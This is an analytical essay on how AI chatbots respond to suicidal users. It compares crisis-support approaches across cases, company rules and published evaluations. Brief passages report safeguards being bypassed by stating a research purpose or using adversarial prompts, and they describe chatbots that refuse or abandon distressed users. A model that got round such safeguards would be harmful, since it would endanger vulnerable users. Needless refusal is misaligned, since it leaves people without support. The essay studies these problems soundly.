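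How a service responds to her depends on why it rules out coercion. The argument from disclosure applies to her at least as strongly as to an adult, since she has just said that she won't speak without a promise. The argument from autonomy, that adults may make their own decisions, does not automatically cover a 15-year-old, because most legal systems let her make only some decisions for herself. A service that would keep an adult's secret but not hers is relying mainly on autonomy, and it would need the argument from disclosure to justify keeping hers as well.

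Telling her family can also put her in danger. Young callers often tell Trans Lifeline that another helpline intervened without their consent. For some, the intervention revealed to their families that they were trans, and led to abuse, rejection or sudden homelessness. These accounts don't show how often this happens. But 988 Lifeline considers the danger serious enough to cover in counsellors' training, which gives the example of LGBTQ+ young people who are not out to their parents.

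OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT leave little room for promising a teenager secrecy. Under *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the model should put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and take extra care when they ask it to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. It should also be open about what they can expect, and OpenAI may alert their parents.

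ChatGPT therefore can't truthfully promise to tell nobody, and it should explain this before she says more, because she might reasonably feel tricked if she found out afterwards. It could say, "I can't promise that nobody will find out, but I can tell you when that might happen, and help you choose who to tell." She may then stop writing, which is the drawback of keeping the option of an alert.

If she stays, the approaches have more in common. With safety planning, the chatbot would help her find one adult she trusts, perhaps an aunt or a teacher, to name in the fourth step of a plan. With referral, it would direct her to a youth helpline or a school counsellor and could help her write the first message. Both approaches give her a say in who finds out, though she can't have complete secrecy.

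The answer could be the opposite if she is not safe at home. If her father is violent, alerting him could be worse than doing nothing, and it would be better to alert a child protection service or another relative. In that case, child abuse laws might require even Trans Lifeline to make a report. A chatbot should therefore ask what she thinks would happen if her parents knew. Her answer would be of little use, however, if the company's alerts could go only to the parent who linked the account.

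Her age matters too, and the company may not know it. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, but this rule doesn't cover how the model should respond to a child who is already writing to it. In December 2025, OpenAI was introducing software that estimates users' ages and treats them as under 18 when it is unsure, so some adults will receive a teenager's protections and lose some privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz consider it an open question whether 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds should have the same safeguards. A 17-year-old who passively wishes to be dead has a much stronger claim to privacy than a 13-year-old with a suicide plan.

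### A factual question with an unclear purpose

Someone with no earlier messages asks a factual question about suicide. The person might be a nurse, a novelist or someone preparing an attempt.

Whether a chatbot should answer a question about suicide depends mainly on what the answer would enable a reader to do. The number of suicides in a country each year is harmless, and a chatbot should simply give it. But Whiteside says that chatbots must always refuse to give information that would help someone carry out an attempt, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show crisis resources instead.

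Withholding information does not conflict with the non-coercive approach, because it forces nobody to do anything. Respecting someone's right to decide is a reason not to stop them by force, but it does not oblige anyone to help them. The law in Britain and Ireland makes a similar distinction. Momtazian and McCarthy note that helpline volunteers have no legal duty to call for help, but that anyone who encourages or assists a suicide can be criminally liable.

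The difficult questions have a legitimate professional use, but the answers could also help someone attempt suicide. Helpers can disagree about whether it is worse to refuse a professional or to answer someone in crisis. A nurse who is wrongly refused can usually find the answer in a textbook within minutes, while the harm from answering someone in crisis may be irreversible, which favours withholding the dangerous detail. But refusing to discuss suicide at all could make someone in distress feel that the subject is forbidden, so the chatbot should explain what it won't provide and continue the conversation.

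The person's earlier messages could settle how to respond. Under the Anthropic instructions, if someone has mentioned distress and then asks for information they could use for self-harm, Claude should withhold it and talk about the distress. If the question is purely informational, Claude should answer and offer to help find support, but list services only if the user asks. A stated purpose is weaker evidence. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who told a chatbot that a question was for research when he was suicidal.

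A closing note is easy to ignore, and a student who asks ten questions will see it ten times. When a question is worrying, it would be better to ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, because that invites a reply. If the person says yes, a helper who uses safety planning would move on to a plan, a referrer would suggest a service, and a peer supporter would ask what has been happening in their life.

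None of the approaches would justify an alert based on the question alone, because the question shows neither intent nor an attempt. A company that contacted relatives over such questions would mostly frighten the families of students, writers and health workers.

### A terminally ill adult asking about assisted dying

A man with terminal cancer lives where assisted dying is legal, meaning that a clinician may help an eligible person end their life. He asks whether he might qualify. The rules differ between countries. In Oregon, whose law took effect in 1997, two doctors must confirm that an adult is likely to die within six months and is able to make the decision.

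His question differs from a suicidal crisis in ways that matter to every approach. He is likely to die soon whatever he decides. Crisis help mostly aims to get someone through a few dangerous hours, but he is asking about a formal process in which doctors check whether his wish is informed and voluntary, and he can withdraw at any point. These checks reduce much of the soft paternalist's worry about a hasty or confused choice.

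The chatbot should therefore treat this as a question about a lawful medical service. It can explain who is eligible and how to apply, suggest that he talk to his doctor, and describe how palliative care can help with pain and fear. Opening with a crisis-line number would imply that he had misunderstood his own situation. Even Anthropic's standard closing note for factual questions about suicide would be out of place. It would be kinder to ask how he is coping, and the chatbot would probably learn more.

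Critics think this distinction is too sharp. Some disability rights groups argue that it treats a wish to die as an emergency in healthy people but as reasonable in people who are ill or disabled. The man in this case may also feel that he is a burden, have treatable depression or pain, or be under pressure from a relative. These are good reasons to ask about his circumstances, but they don't justify assuming that he is in crisis or withholding lawful information from him.

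A service can discuss a planned death openly and still respond to danger. Compassion in Dying is a British charity that helps people plan for the end of life. Under its *Confidentiality policy*, helpline staff try to get a caller's consent before they contact a doctor, the local authority or, in some cases, the emergency services, but they may share information without consent to keep the caller or someone else safe.

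The answer would change if he said the process was too slow and he meant to end his life alone tonight. He would then be in a suicidal crisis, and the chatbot should not offer him less help than anyone else because he is ill. If he lived where assisted dying is illegal, the chatbot could still explain the law, palliative care and his right to refuse treatment, but it should not help him get round the law.

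The four approaches hardly conflict on the facts he gives. The more likely problem is that a classifier mistakes his question for a crisis. A banner would be a minor irritation, but an alert to a relative could reveal a decision he had not yet discussed with anyone.

### The cases side by side

The table assumes that none of the missing facts has come to light. Under every approach, the chatbot would also listen and keep talking.

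| Case | Safety planning | Referral | Non-consensual intervention | Non-coercive approach | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who refuses crisis lines | Write a plan that relies on other contacts | Suggest her doctor or a line with different rules | Call nobody tonight, but keep the option | Promise never to call anyone unless she asks | Apparent tonight, real over the promise |
| Adult who forbids a call during an attempt | Leave the plan and urge him to call an ambulance | Urge him to call an ambulance | Send help if his location is known | Keep offering help; services differ on overriding a refusal | Real |
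| 15-year-old who demands secrecy | Find a trusted adult to include in a plan | Suggest a youth helpline or school counsellor | Alert a parent, or someone else if home is unsafe | Some services keep the secret; others report an identifiable child at serious risk | Real |
| Factual question with an unclear purpose | Ask about suicide, and plan if the answer is yes | Answer what is harmless and offer to find support | Send no alert over one question | Answer what is harmless and assume nothing | Mostly apparent |
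| Terminally ill adult asking about assisted dying | Make no plan unless he is in crisis | Suggest his doctor and palliative care | Send no alert | Answer, and respect his decision | Apparent |

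## What chatbots are told to do and what tests have found

Chatbot companies have already settled many of the questions in these five cases in the written rules they give their models. A rule such as "stay in the conversation" or "offer a crisis line" favours one approach over another, though companies rarely present it that way. Models don't always follow these rules, so researchers test how chatbots reply to suicidal users.

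### OpenAI's move away from refusal

Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI's rules changed comes from *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before dying by suicide filed in San Francisco in August 2025. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules twice. Under guidelines from 2022, the model had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under this version, the model should give a suicidal user space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not change the subject or quit the conversation. The parents alleged that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited content and instead asked the model to take care in risky situations.

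The parents argued that OpenAI had put engagement ahead of safety, but the 2024 rule against quitting the conversation closely resembles what crisis helpers do. Samaritans volunteers also stay with the caller and let them feel heard. Kaveladze and colleagues criticise chatbot companies for ending conversations too soon. However, ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the rule may keep a suicidal person talking to a model that is becoming less safe.

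In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that the teenager had misused the product and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, it shows only that ChatGPT made referrals, and most people do not follow a referral. The parents faulted OpenAI for letting the conversation continue, so the two sides were in effect arguing about which approach a chatbot should follow.

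OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which of the current rules take priority. Users and businesses can change the defaults, such as tone, but not the hard rules, most of which forbid the model to contribute to serious harm. A user can therefore ask for blunter replies but can't, on paper, talk ChatGPT out of a rule against contributing to physical harm. Users under 18 get further protections. OpenAI also commits not to train its models to keep people chatting when this does them no good, which bears directly on the parents' charge.

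The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to treat a suicidal user, but not how often ChatGPT does so. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of what its models can do, and acknowledges that training can lag behind or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. The Model Spec covers only the model. Separate rules govern monitoring, parental alerts and Trusted Contact, the opt-in alert to a friend or relative.

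### Notes that carry over between chats

A model that sees only the current chat can miss a danger that was obvious in an earlier chat. For example, someone might describe a suicide plan on Monday and ask a factual question that seems harmless on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries" for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about signs of danger in earlier chats. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

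In internal tests of difficult suicide and self-harm cases, OpenAI found that safe replies "improved by 50%" within long conversations after this and other changes. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. But these figures mean little without the starting rates, which OpenAI did not give. If, hypothetically, 40% of replies had been safe before, a 50% relative improvement would raise this to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe.

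The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a summary could make ChatGPT more cautious with a user for as long as the note lasts, while an error in a reply affects only that chat. NICE's committee had a similar concern about fixed risk labels in health records. Deleting old notes reduces this problem but also removes information about past crises, which are among the more reliable signs of future risk. Because of the notes, what a user writes about suicide in one chat may also affect the next.

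### Claude's instructions

Anthropic publishes Claude's main system prompt. The 1 September 2026 version, for Claude Fable 5.1, combines safety planning with referral. Claude may help with a safety plan, but it must not name or describe any suicide method, even to tell the user what to put out of reach, because mentioning a method could trigger them. A clinician would normally discuss what to put out of reach in specific terms. Claude can still ask whether anything at home worries the user and who could look after it, but it can't list items they might have overlooked.

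Claude must still offer resources to someone who has had a bad experience with crisis services, so referral remains an option. It must not give assurances about a crisis line's confidentiality or its contact with the authorities. This rule prevents Claude from making a promise that someone else will break, but it also means Claude can't make the non-coercive approach's main offer, at least on behalf of any service it recommends.

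Some rules conflict with established treatment for self-injury. Claude must not suggest substitutes that cause physical discomfort or a sensory shock, because Anthropic believes these reinforce the pattern. Yet the skills Saltz and Leibowicz list from dialectical behaviour therapy include changes of temperature. Therapists who practise this therapy also acknowledge what self-injury does for a person, such as relieving unbearable emotion, whereas Claude must never tell someone that it helps, even if they say so themselves. Anthropic's caution is understandable, since a therapist, unlike Claude, can see how a patient responds to such advice and adjust it the next week. But Claude may not help a user practise these skills even if they learned them in therapy.

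Other instructions were clearly not written with a crisis in mind. Claude is told not to ask users to stay if they seem ready to end the conversation. This sensibly guards against a chatbot that tries to keep people talking, but a crisis-line counsellor who feared for someone's safety would try to keep them on the line. Claude is also told to give shorter replies when a conversation "feels risky or off", which could make it curt with a frightened person. However, the prompt calls for consistent care throughout the conversation, so Claude has to work out which instruction matters most. In long conversations, Anthropic can add a reminder to help Claude follow its instructions.

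The published prompt is also incomplete. When Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked Claude about it, Claude replied that further blocks follow the core prompt, including rules on when it may end a conversation. A chatbot can be wrong about its own instructions, but when Anthropic first gave Claude the ability to end conversations in August 2025, it said Claude should not do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves. Such a rule is more important to a suicidal user than most of the public document.

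### Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI

Other companies publish less. Saltz and Leibowicz compared their public documents in February 2026, and some will have changed since. Google's policy said that Gemini would redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if its filters judged that a message probably concerned suicide or self-harm. Kaveladze and colleagues call this policy of referral alone avoidant. Gemini doesn't seem to follow it consistently, since researchers who tested the app between May and July 2026 had full 20-turn conversations with it as simulated suicidal users.

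Meta releases its Llama models for other businesses to build on, and mostly leaves the choice of approach to them. It supplies Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, but each business decides whether to block such messages, show a banner or do nothing. xAI forbids using Grok to promote harm to human life, including the user's own, but this rule doesn't specify how Grok should support someone. Saltz and Leibowicz also note reports that Grok gives crisis resources inconsistently. They found no mention of suicide in the terms of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

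Character.AI, a companion app, lets people talk to invented characters, many of which other users created. It introduced a pop-up with crisis-line details in 2024 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. The pop-up is a referral from the app, while the character, which the user may see as a friend, stays in role.

Referral was therefore the only approach nearly all these companies shared. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, none was passing self-harm cases to the police or connecting users directly to a human helper, although OpenAI had said it might contact the authorities about a teenager. None promised adults that it would never contact the authorities about them.

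### Tests with a single message

In the simplest tests, researchers send a chatbot one message and grade its answer. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, collecting 9,000 answers in all. Thirteen clinicians had rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question directly. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions rated least dangerous and never answered those rated most dangerous, but none of the three reliably distinguished between the intermediate levels of risk. The companies have long since replaced all the models tested.

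*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) repeated a 30-question test of this kind on newer models and on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot. On average, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which are now outdated too, directly answered 54% to 68% of the questions, while Ash answered 11%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never directly answered the most dangerous questions. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, because it usually answered one particular question.

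Ash's low figure is not simply a sign of greater safety, because Ash answered only about 5% of the time even on the questions that clinicians thought least risky. The GPT models always answered those questions. A student looking for a national statistic, or a worried parent trying to understand the subject, would usually get no direct answer from Ash. A good chatbot would answer nearly all the harmless questions and none of the dangerous ones, so an average across all 30 is misleading.

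In another test, Stamatis and colleagues used prompts designed to draw out harmful answers about suicide and self-harm. Ash gave a harmful answer 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5 and 29% for GPT-5.2. When the researchers added that the information was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10%. Stating a purpose, which anyone can do, can therefore weaken even a specialised system. They also found that nearly all the models now resist the more elaborate prompts that had extracted such information from earlier models.

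Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbots in 2025, many of them apps sold for mental health, with increasingly serious messages adapted from the Columbia scale. None met the researchers' original standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 met neither. The chatbots often failed to give a correct emergency number, which is essential under a referral-based standard. The results describe apps as they were in 2025 and are weak evidence about current general-purpose models.

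A crisis banner can fail separately from the model. In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 clinical cases, varied each one in 16 ways and collected 960 responses. Most of the cases did not involve suicide. In those that did, the banner appeared unpredictably, and more often when the patient described no specific method. A helper would want roughly the reverse, because a specific method usually suggests a more developed plan.

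*Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, used a far larger set of 2,044 messages from public collections of mental health conversations. About 60% did not describe a crisis. The researchers collected 30,660 replies from five models and scored them from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five handled indirect signs of risk poorly and relied on stock phrases. The models were small or old even when the study appeared in June 2026.

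Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, one of the five models being tested, to grade these replies. Most of the larger tests also used an AI grader. GPT-4o mini's scores were within one point of a human expert's in 84% of cases, while the two experts' scores were that close to each other in 95%. A grader with this level of agreement can show large differences between models, but it is less reliable for judging a single reply.

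### Why refusing less is not enough

Refusal is easy to measure, so a company could mistake a lower refusal rate for better support. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal and quality of support separately. The researchers gave eight models more than 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it offered only a referral or a disclaimer. They also checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving false information or agreeing uncritically.

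Without extra instructions, Phi-4-mini refused 21 to 28% of the time, and most of the other models hardly ever refused. But on posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, between 18% and 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model. When the researchers added labels describing the suicidal themes in each post, the models that had refused most refused less often, but the share of faulty replies rose significantly in four of the eight models. GPT-4o mini's rose from 39% to 57%. The new faults included suggesting unsuitable support services and needlessly advising escalation. Suppressing refusal inside two of the models also made them engage more, but didn't make their replies reliably safer.

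Telling the models how to respond did help. Clinicians on the research team wrote a protocol with three levels of concern, each with instructions on acknowledging what the person had said, asking about immediate safety and finding support. The protocol and the labels together cut the share of faulty replies on the Reddit posts to between 1.9% and 3.3%, and almost all the improvement came from the protocol.

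Goel and colleagues may overstate the gain somewhat, because the same research group adapted the rubric and wrote the protocol, so the two probably share assumptions. Another AI model did the marking. Of the eight models tested, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was recent, and the rest were small or dated. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that a company's written approach matters a great deal, and that a model can't work one out just from being told that a user is suicidal.

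### Tests with whole conversations

Two models that perform almost equally well on single messages can differ widely in longer conversations. In late 2025, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the older Opus 4.1, both now outdated. On single messages that showed clear risk, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Opus 4.1 97.2%. In conversations with several exchanges, the figures were 86% and 56%. Anthropic also had the models take over real conversations that earlier versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Anthropic ran these tests itself, judged them by its own standards, and left out the system prompt that users' conversations include.

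In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (October 2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 American clinicians and trainees to write messages as fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one at a time. The same participants rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, a freely available model that was comparable to GPT-4o mini at the time and is now well out of date.

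The model almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking in just 14%. Invitations also became rarer as the client revealed more. After a disclosure of self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% at the start of a conversation and 0.8% by the seventh exchange. Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal and worry that people may experience it as rejection. That is plausible, though a chatbot that offers no invitation will still answer the next message. The lack of an invitation mainly hurts users who already fear they have said too much.

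The most useful comparison between products is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which tested six products through their public interfaces between May and July 2026. Most of the researchers worked for Singapore's media regulator. In their test, called MIRROR-Eval, an AI model played six invented people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow. Each person had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. The test produced 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, or "red flags", and seven protective ones.

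| Product | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |

Even the two best products had at least one red flag in nearly half of their conversations. The character that presents itself as a therapist did worst, which is alarming because a suicidal user might deliberately choose it. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still did badly, so recognising a crisis does not ensure a safe response. Grok's share of conversations with five or more flags rose from 65% for people with suicidal thoughts to 100% for people with a plan, who are at greater risk, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%.

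Marking errors can't easily explain the wide gaps between the best and worst products, but the exact percentages are less certain. Six experts reviewed Liao and colleagues' definitions but not the AI model's marks. The invented users spoke in ways typical of Singapore, which may have led some models to make more mistakes than others. By December 2026, none of the general-purpose models in the table was still its maker's strongest.

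### What the marking schemes reward

A test of suicide support needs a standard of good support, and helpers disagree about what that is. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the American mental health company Spring Health, shows how much the results can depend on the standard. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model plays 100 invented users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide, and has two conversations with the chatbot as each user. Another model then answers up to 35 questions about the chatbot's replies.

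It rates the chatbot on five dimensions: noticing possible risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. The worst fault on each dimension determines its rating. A chatbot gets the lowest rating, "high potential for harm", if it fails to give crisis resources when they are called for, to ask about safety when someone may be at risk, or to escalate an immediate danger. Gatekeepers and 988 counsellors are held to the same standards.

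In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested whether people would apply the rubric in the same way. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since replaced. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric. Their agreement shows that the rubric is clear enough to apply consistently, but it doesn't show that a chatbot that scores well helps people. The clinicians also had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were.

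In MIRROR-Eval, a chatbot gets credit for providing crisis resources, listening without judgement and countering suicidal thoughts, among other things. However, a conversation counts as harmful only if it contains at least one of nine red flags, and leaving out a crisis-line number is not one of them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation without red flags may still offer inadequate support.

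Two hypothetical chatbots reply to the woman who has had suicidal thoughts for years and will never call a crisis line again. The first says it is sorry, gives her a crisis-line number and ends the conversation. The second follows the non-coercive approach. It says that it is an AI, acknowledges her suicidal thoughts, and asks whether she means to act on them tonight, what has made life so hard, and whether there is anyone she would like to have with her. It offers to keep talking but gives no number, because she has said she doesn't want one. Nobody has tested these replies, but the published definitions suggest the following marks.

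| Marking scheme | Gives a number and ends the chat | Listens and asks, but gives no number |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | High potential for harm, for not asking about her safety | High potential for harm, for giving no crisis resources |
| MIRROR-Eval | Credit for the number, with a possible red flag for deflecting | Credit for listening and encouraging human contact, with no red flag |
| Judd and colleagues | No invitation to continue and no clear recognition of the risk | No specific resource |
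| Goel and colleagues | Refusal | Engagement |

The non-coercive reply would therefore count as dangerous under VERA-MH and as safe under MIRROR-Eval. It would do worse under VERA-MH if it followed the Alternatives to Suicide groups more closely by not asking about risk at all. If the woman were in immediate danger and the chatbot accepted her refusal of an ambulance without urging her to reconsider, it would also fail for not escalating.

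A chatbot can avoid most of this conflict. It could refuse to use force and still mention a line that never calls the police without consent, leaving the choice to her. That would probably satisfy VERA-MH, and many supporters of the non-coercive approach would accept it. The remaining conflict is over risk assessment and what to do when someone in immediate danger refuses help, where the helpers themselves disagree.

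The six experts who reviewed MIRROR-Eval did not all agree on where support becomes harmful. At least five accepted nearly every definition of a harmful behaviour, but only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care". That definition matters most to the choice between approaches, because a chatbot that keeps talking to someone who refuses other help could look like either a good listener or a poor substitute for professional care. The researchers revised their rubric after the experts commented.

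Belli and colleagues also test only the model's text and ignore banners, pop-ups and human reviewers, which affects some of VERA-MH's verdicts. If a company showed crisis-line numbers in a banner so that the model could concentrate on the conversation, VERA-MH would mark the model down for giving no resources, although the user would have them on the screen. A company that trained its models to score well might end up with models that repeat the numbers in the banner.

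### Twenty thousand real conversations

Simulated users may not write like real ones, so Stamatis and colleagues also audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. For example, one user referred to suicidal thoughts in a private code of shapes and colours, which a test designer would be unlikely to invent.

An AI model searched the conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-injury and flagged 800. Ash's own classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash had still provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three all concerned self-injury.

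The researchers reported a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations, but many of the 800 were false alarms. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the model failed in 3.75%. That rate is a better measure of how the model performs without the classifier's help.

Clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations in case the search had missed some. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had provided resources in all of them. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations, but 99% of the sample had nothing to do with suicide or self-injury. For people at risk, six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The audit gives good reason to think Ash usually offers resources, but the random sample is too small to show how often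 it fails. People who choose a mental health app may also write about suicide more openly than people who use ChatGPT for other things.

In this audit, success meant that Ash had provided crisis resources. The researchers did not know whether anyone used them. Like all the other tests described here, the audit measured what a chatbot wrote, not whether the user was safer afterwards. In one of the three failures, a user wanted to self-injure and Ash calmed the conversation without mentioning a crisis line, but the user later left feedback saying that they felt much better and that the urge had gone.

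## How a developer should choose an approach

Without evidence on which approach leaves users safer, a developer has to choose partly by weighing arguments. Most of these arguments are sound within limits, but they support different policies.

### Following the best-tested method

A developer who trusts clinical evidence might reason like this:

1. When a mistake could cost a life, a helper should use the method with the best evidence.
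2. Of the four approaches, safety planning has the best evidence.
3. A chatbot should therefore offer safety planning first.

The second premise is fairly well supported for adults, but the conclusion doesn't follow directly, because people in the trials usually had a clinician's help and follow-up calls as well as a plan. Nobody has properly tested any of the four approaches in a general-purpose chatbot.

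The developer can argue that this gap affects all four approaches equally and that a chatbot has to respond somehow, so it makes sense to compare how much harm each would do if it didn't work. A useless safety plan wastes ten minutes and may give some false reassurance, while a needless police visit can do lasting damage. Safety planning is therefore a sensible starting point for adults. The case is weaker for a 15-year-old, because the studies of young people found no clear benefit.

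### Doing only what a chatbot can do reliably

A more cautious developer might argue that a helper should offer only what it can do dependably. On this view, a chatbot should give the right phone number and stop, because it can do that dependably but can't be relied on to handle an hour's conversation with a suicidal person.

This assumes that stopping the conversation is harmless, which Saltz and Leibowicz dispute. They argue that a chatbot that could have helped may in effect abandon the user by cutting the conversation off. Similarly, a teacher who hears a pupil mention suicide, hands over a leaflet and leaves the room has said nothing wrong but has not made the pupil any safer.

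Still, some chatbots respond so badly that stopping is the better option. One is the "therapist" character that did worst in the Singapore researchers' tests. Its maker has good reason to hand users over quickly, though withdrawing the character would be better. The case for stopping weakens as models improve, so a company that chooses this approach should say in advance what test results would change its policy.

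### One rule for millions of people

Crisis centres differ widely in how often they send emergency services. This is unfair to callers, but it also limits the harm from mistakes, because one centre's bad practice affects only its own callers. A chatbot company usually sets one rule for all its users. If 1.8 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and a rule harms one in 10,000 of them, it harms 180 people every week.

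Scale multiplies missed opportunities as well as harms, so the size of the audience alone doesn't justify the most cautious rule or any other. If staying in the conversation led one user in 1,000 to tell a friend, 1,800 people a week would do so. A company would lose that benefit if its AI gave a crisis line number and ended the conversation.

A company should have more evidence before introducing a rule whose effects are harder to reverse. It can try a new rule on a small share of users and withdraw it if the results are bad. This works well for the wording of a question, which engineers can change overnight. It works less well for sending police or alerting a parent, because withdrawing the rule doesn't undo the visits and alerts that have already happened.

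### Liability and safe harbours

A company might also choose the approach least likely to get it sued. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that this would hurt users. No chatbot can prevent every suicide, so if a company can be liable whenever a conversation is later linked to a death, talking about suicide becomes riskier for it than refusing. Companies will then push crisis lines at the first sign of distress or end the conversation, and may invest less in detecting suicidal thoughts. Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider a shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post.

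Kaveladze and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour, in which developers would have to show that they follow agreed guidelines. They also want developers to cooperate with independent audits.

Legal pressure plausibly gives developers an incentive to make chatbots say less, but OpenAI did not return to blanket refusal after a family sued it in August 2025. Over the following year it introduced parental alerts, safety summaries and Trusted Contact. Nobody outside the company can tell how far the lawsuit prompted these changes, but they are a reason to doubt that legal pressure always has that effect.

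The main objection is that a shield gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves bereaved families without a remedy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues for the opposite change, a statutory duty to design chatbots with reasonable care. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, suggests giving AI companies a duty to protect or warn. The *Tarasoff* case in California established that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. If lawmakers extended such a duty to suicide, it would favour escalation, because a company could defend a needless alert more easily than a failure to send one.

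Supporters of safe harbours can reply that a company should have to earn the protection, though how much it would have to do depends on the text. Utah already has a safe harbour for mental health chatbots, in Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*. The *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act* proposes a much looser one. It is a draft that a member submitted to ALEC, a conservative network of American state legislators and businesses.

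| | Utah's law | The draft submitted to ALEC |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects against | Claims of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law | Nearly all claims over the chatbot's design or output |
| Clinicians | Licensed therapists must take part in development and review | No requirement |
| Testing | Before release and regularly afterwards | No requirement |
| Acute danger | Protocols for responding in real time | A description of how the company will respond |
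| When the protection fails | The company broke its own filed policy | The company broke its filed policy, or acted with fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

Under the ALEC draft, a company could protect itself by filing a policy of showing a crisis number and ending the chat. Utah's defence requires far more, including tests to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. No published study comes close to showing this for suicidal users. But the defence is narrow and would not stop a family from suing for negligence.

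Neither text favours any of the four approaches, and both target mental health products. The ALEC draft covers only chatbots whose makers "clearly and frequently" market them for mental health, which would leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A safe harbour meant to improve crisis support would have to include these general-purpose chatbots. It should also depend on evidence that users reach help, since a company can file a good policy and still have a chatbot that doesn't follow it.

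### Letting users choose in advance

The developer could instead ask users what they want. They know things that the company doesn't, such as whether their family is hostile or how the police treated them last time, and they can weigh these better on a calm afternoon than during a crisis. Psychiatric advance directives rest on the same reasoning. Trusted Contact applies it to one decision, and a fuller directive for a chatbot might ask:

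- Whom should the chatbot encourage you to contact?
- May the company contact that person itself?
- May it send an ambulance, and to what address?
- Is there anyone it must never tell?
- What should happen if you object at the time?

The woman who will never call a crisis line again could name a friend to contact and rule out calling the police. The answer to the third question would also give the company the address it usually lacks.

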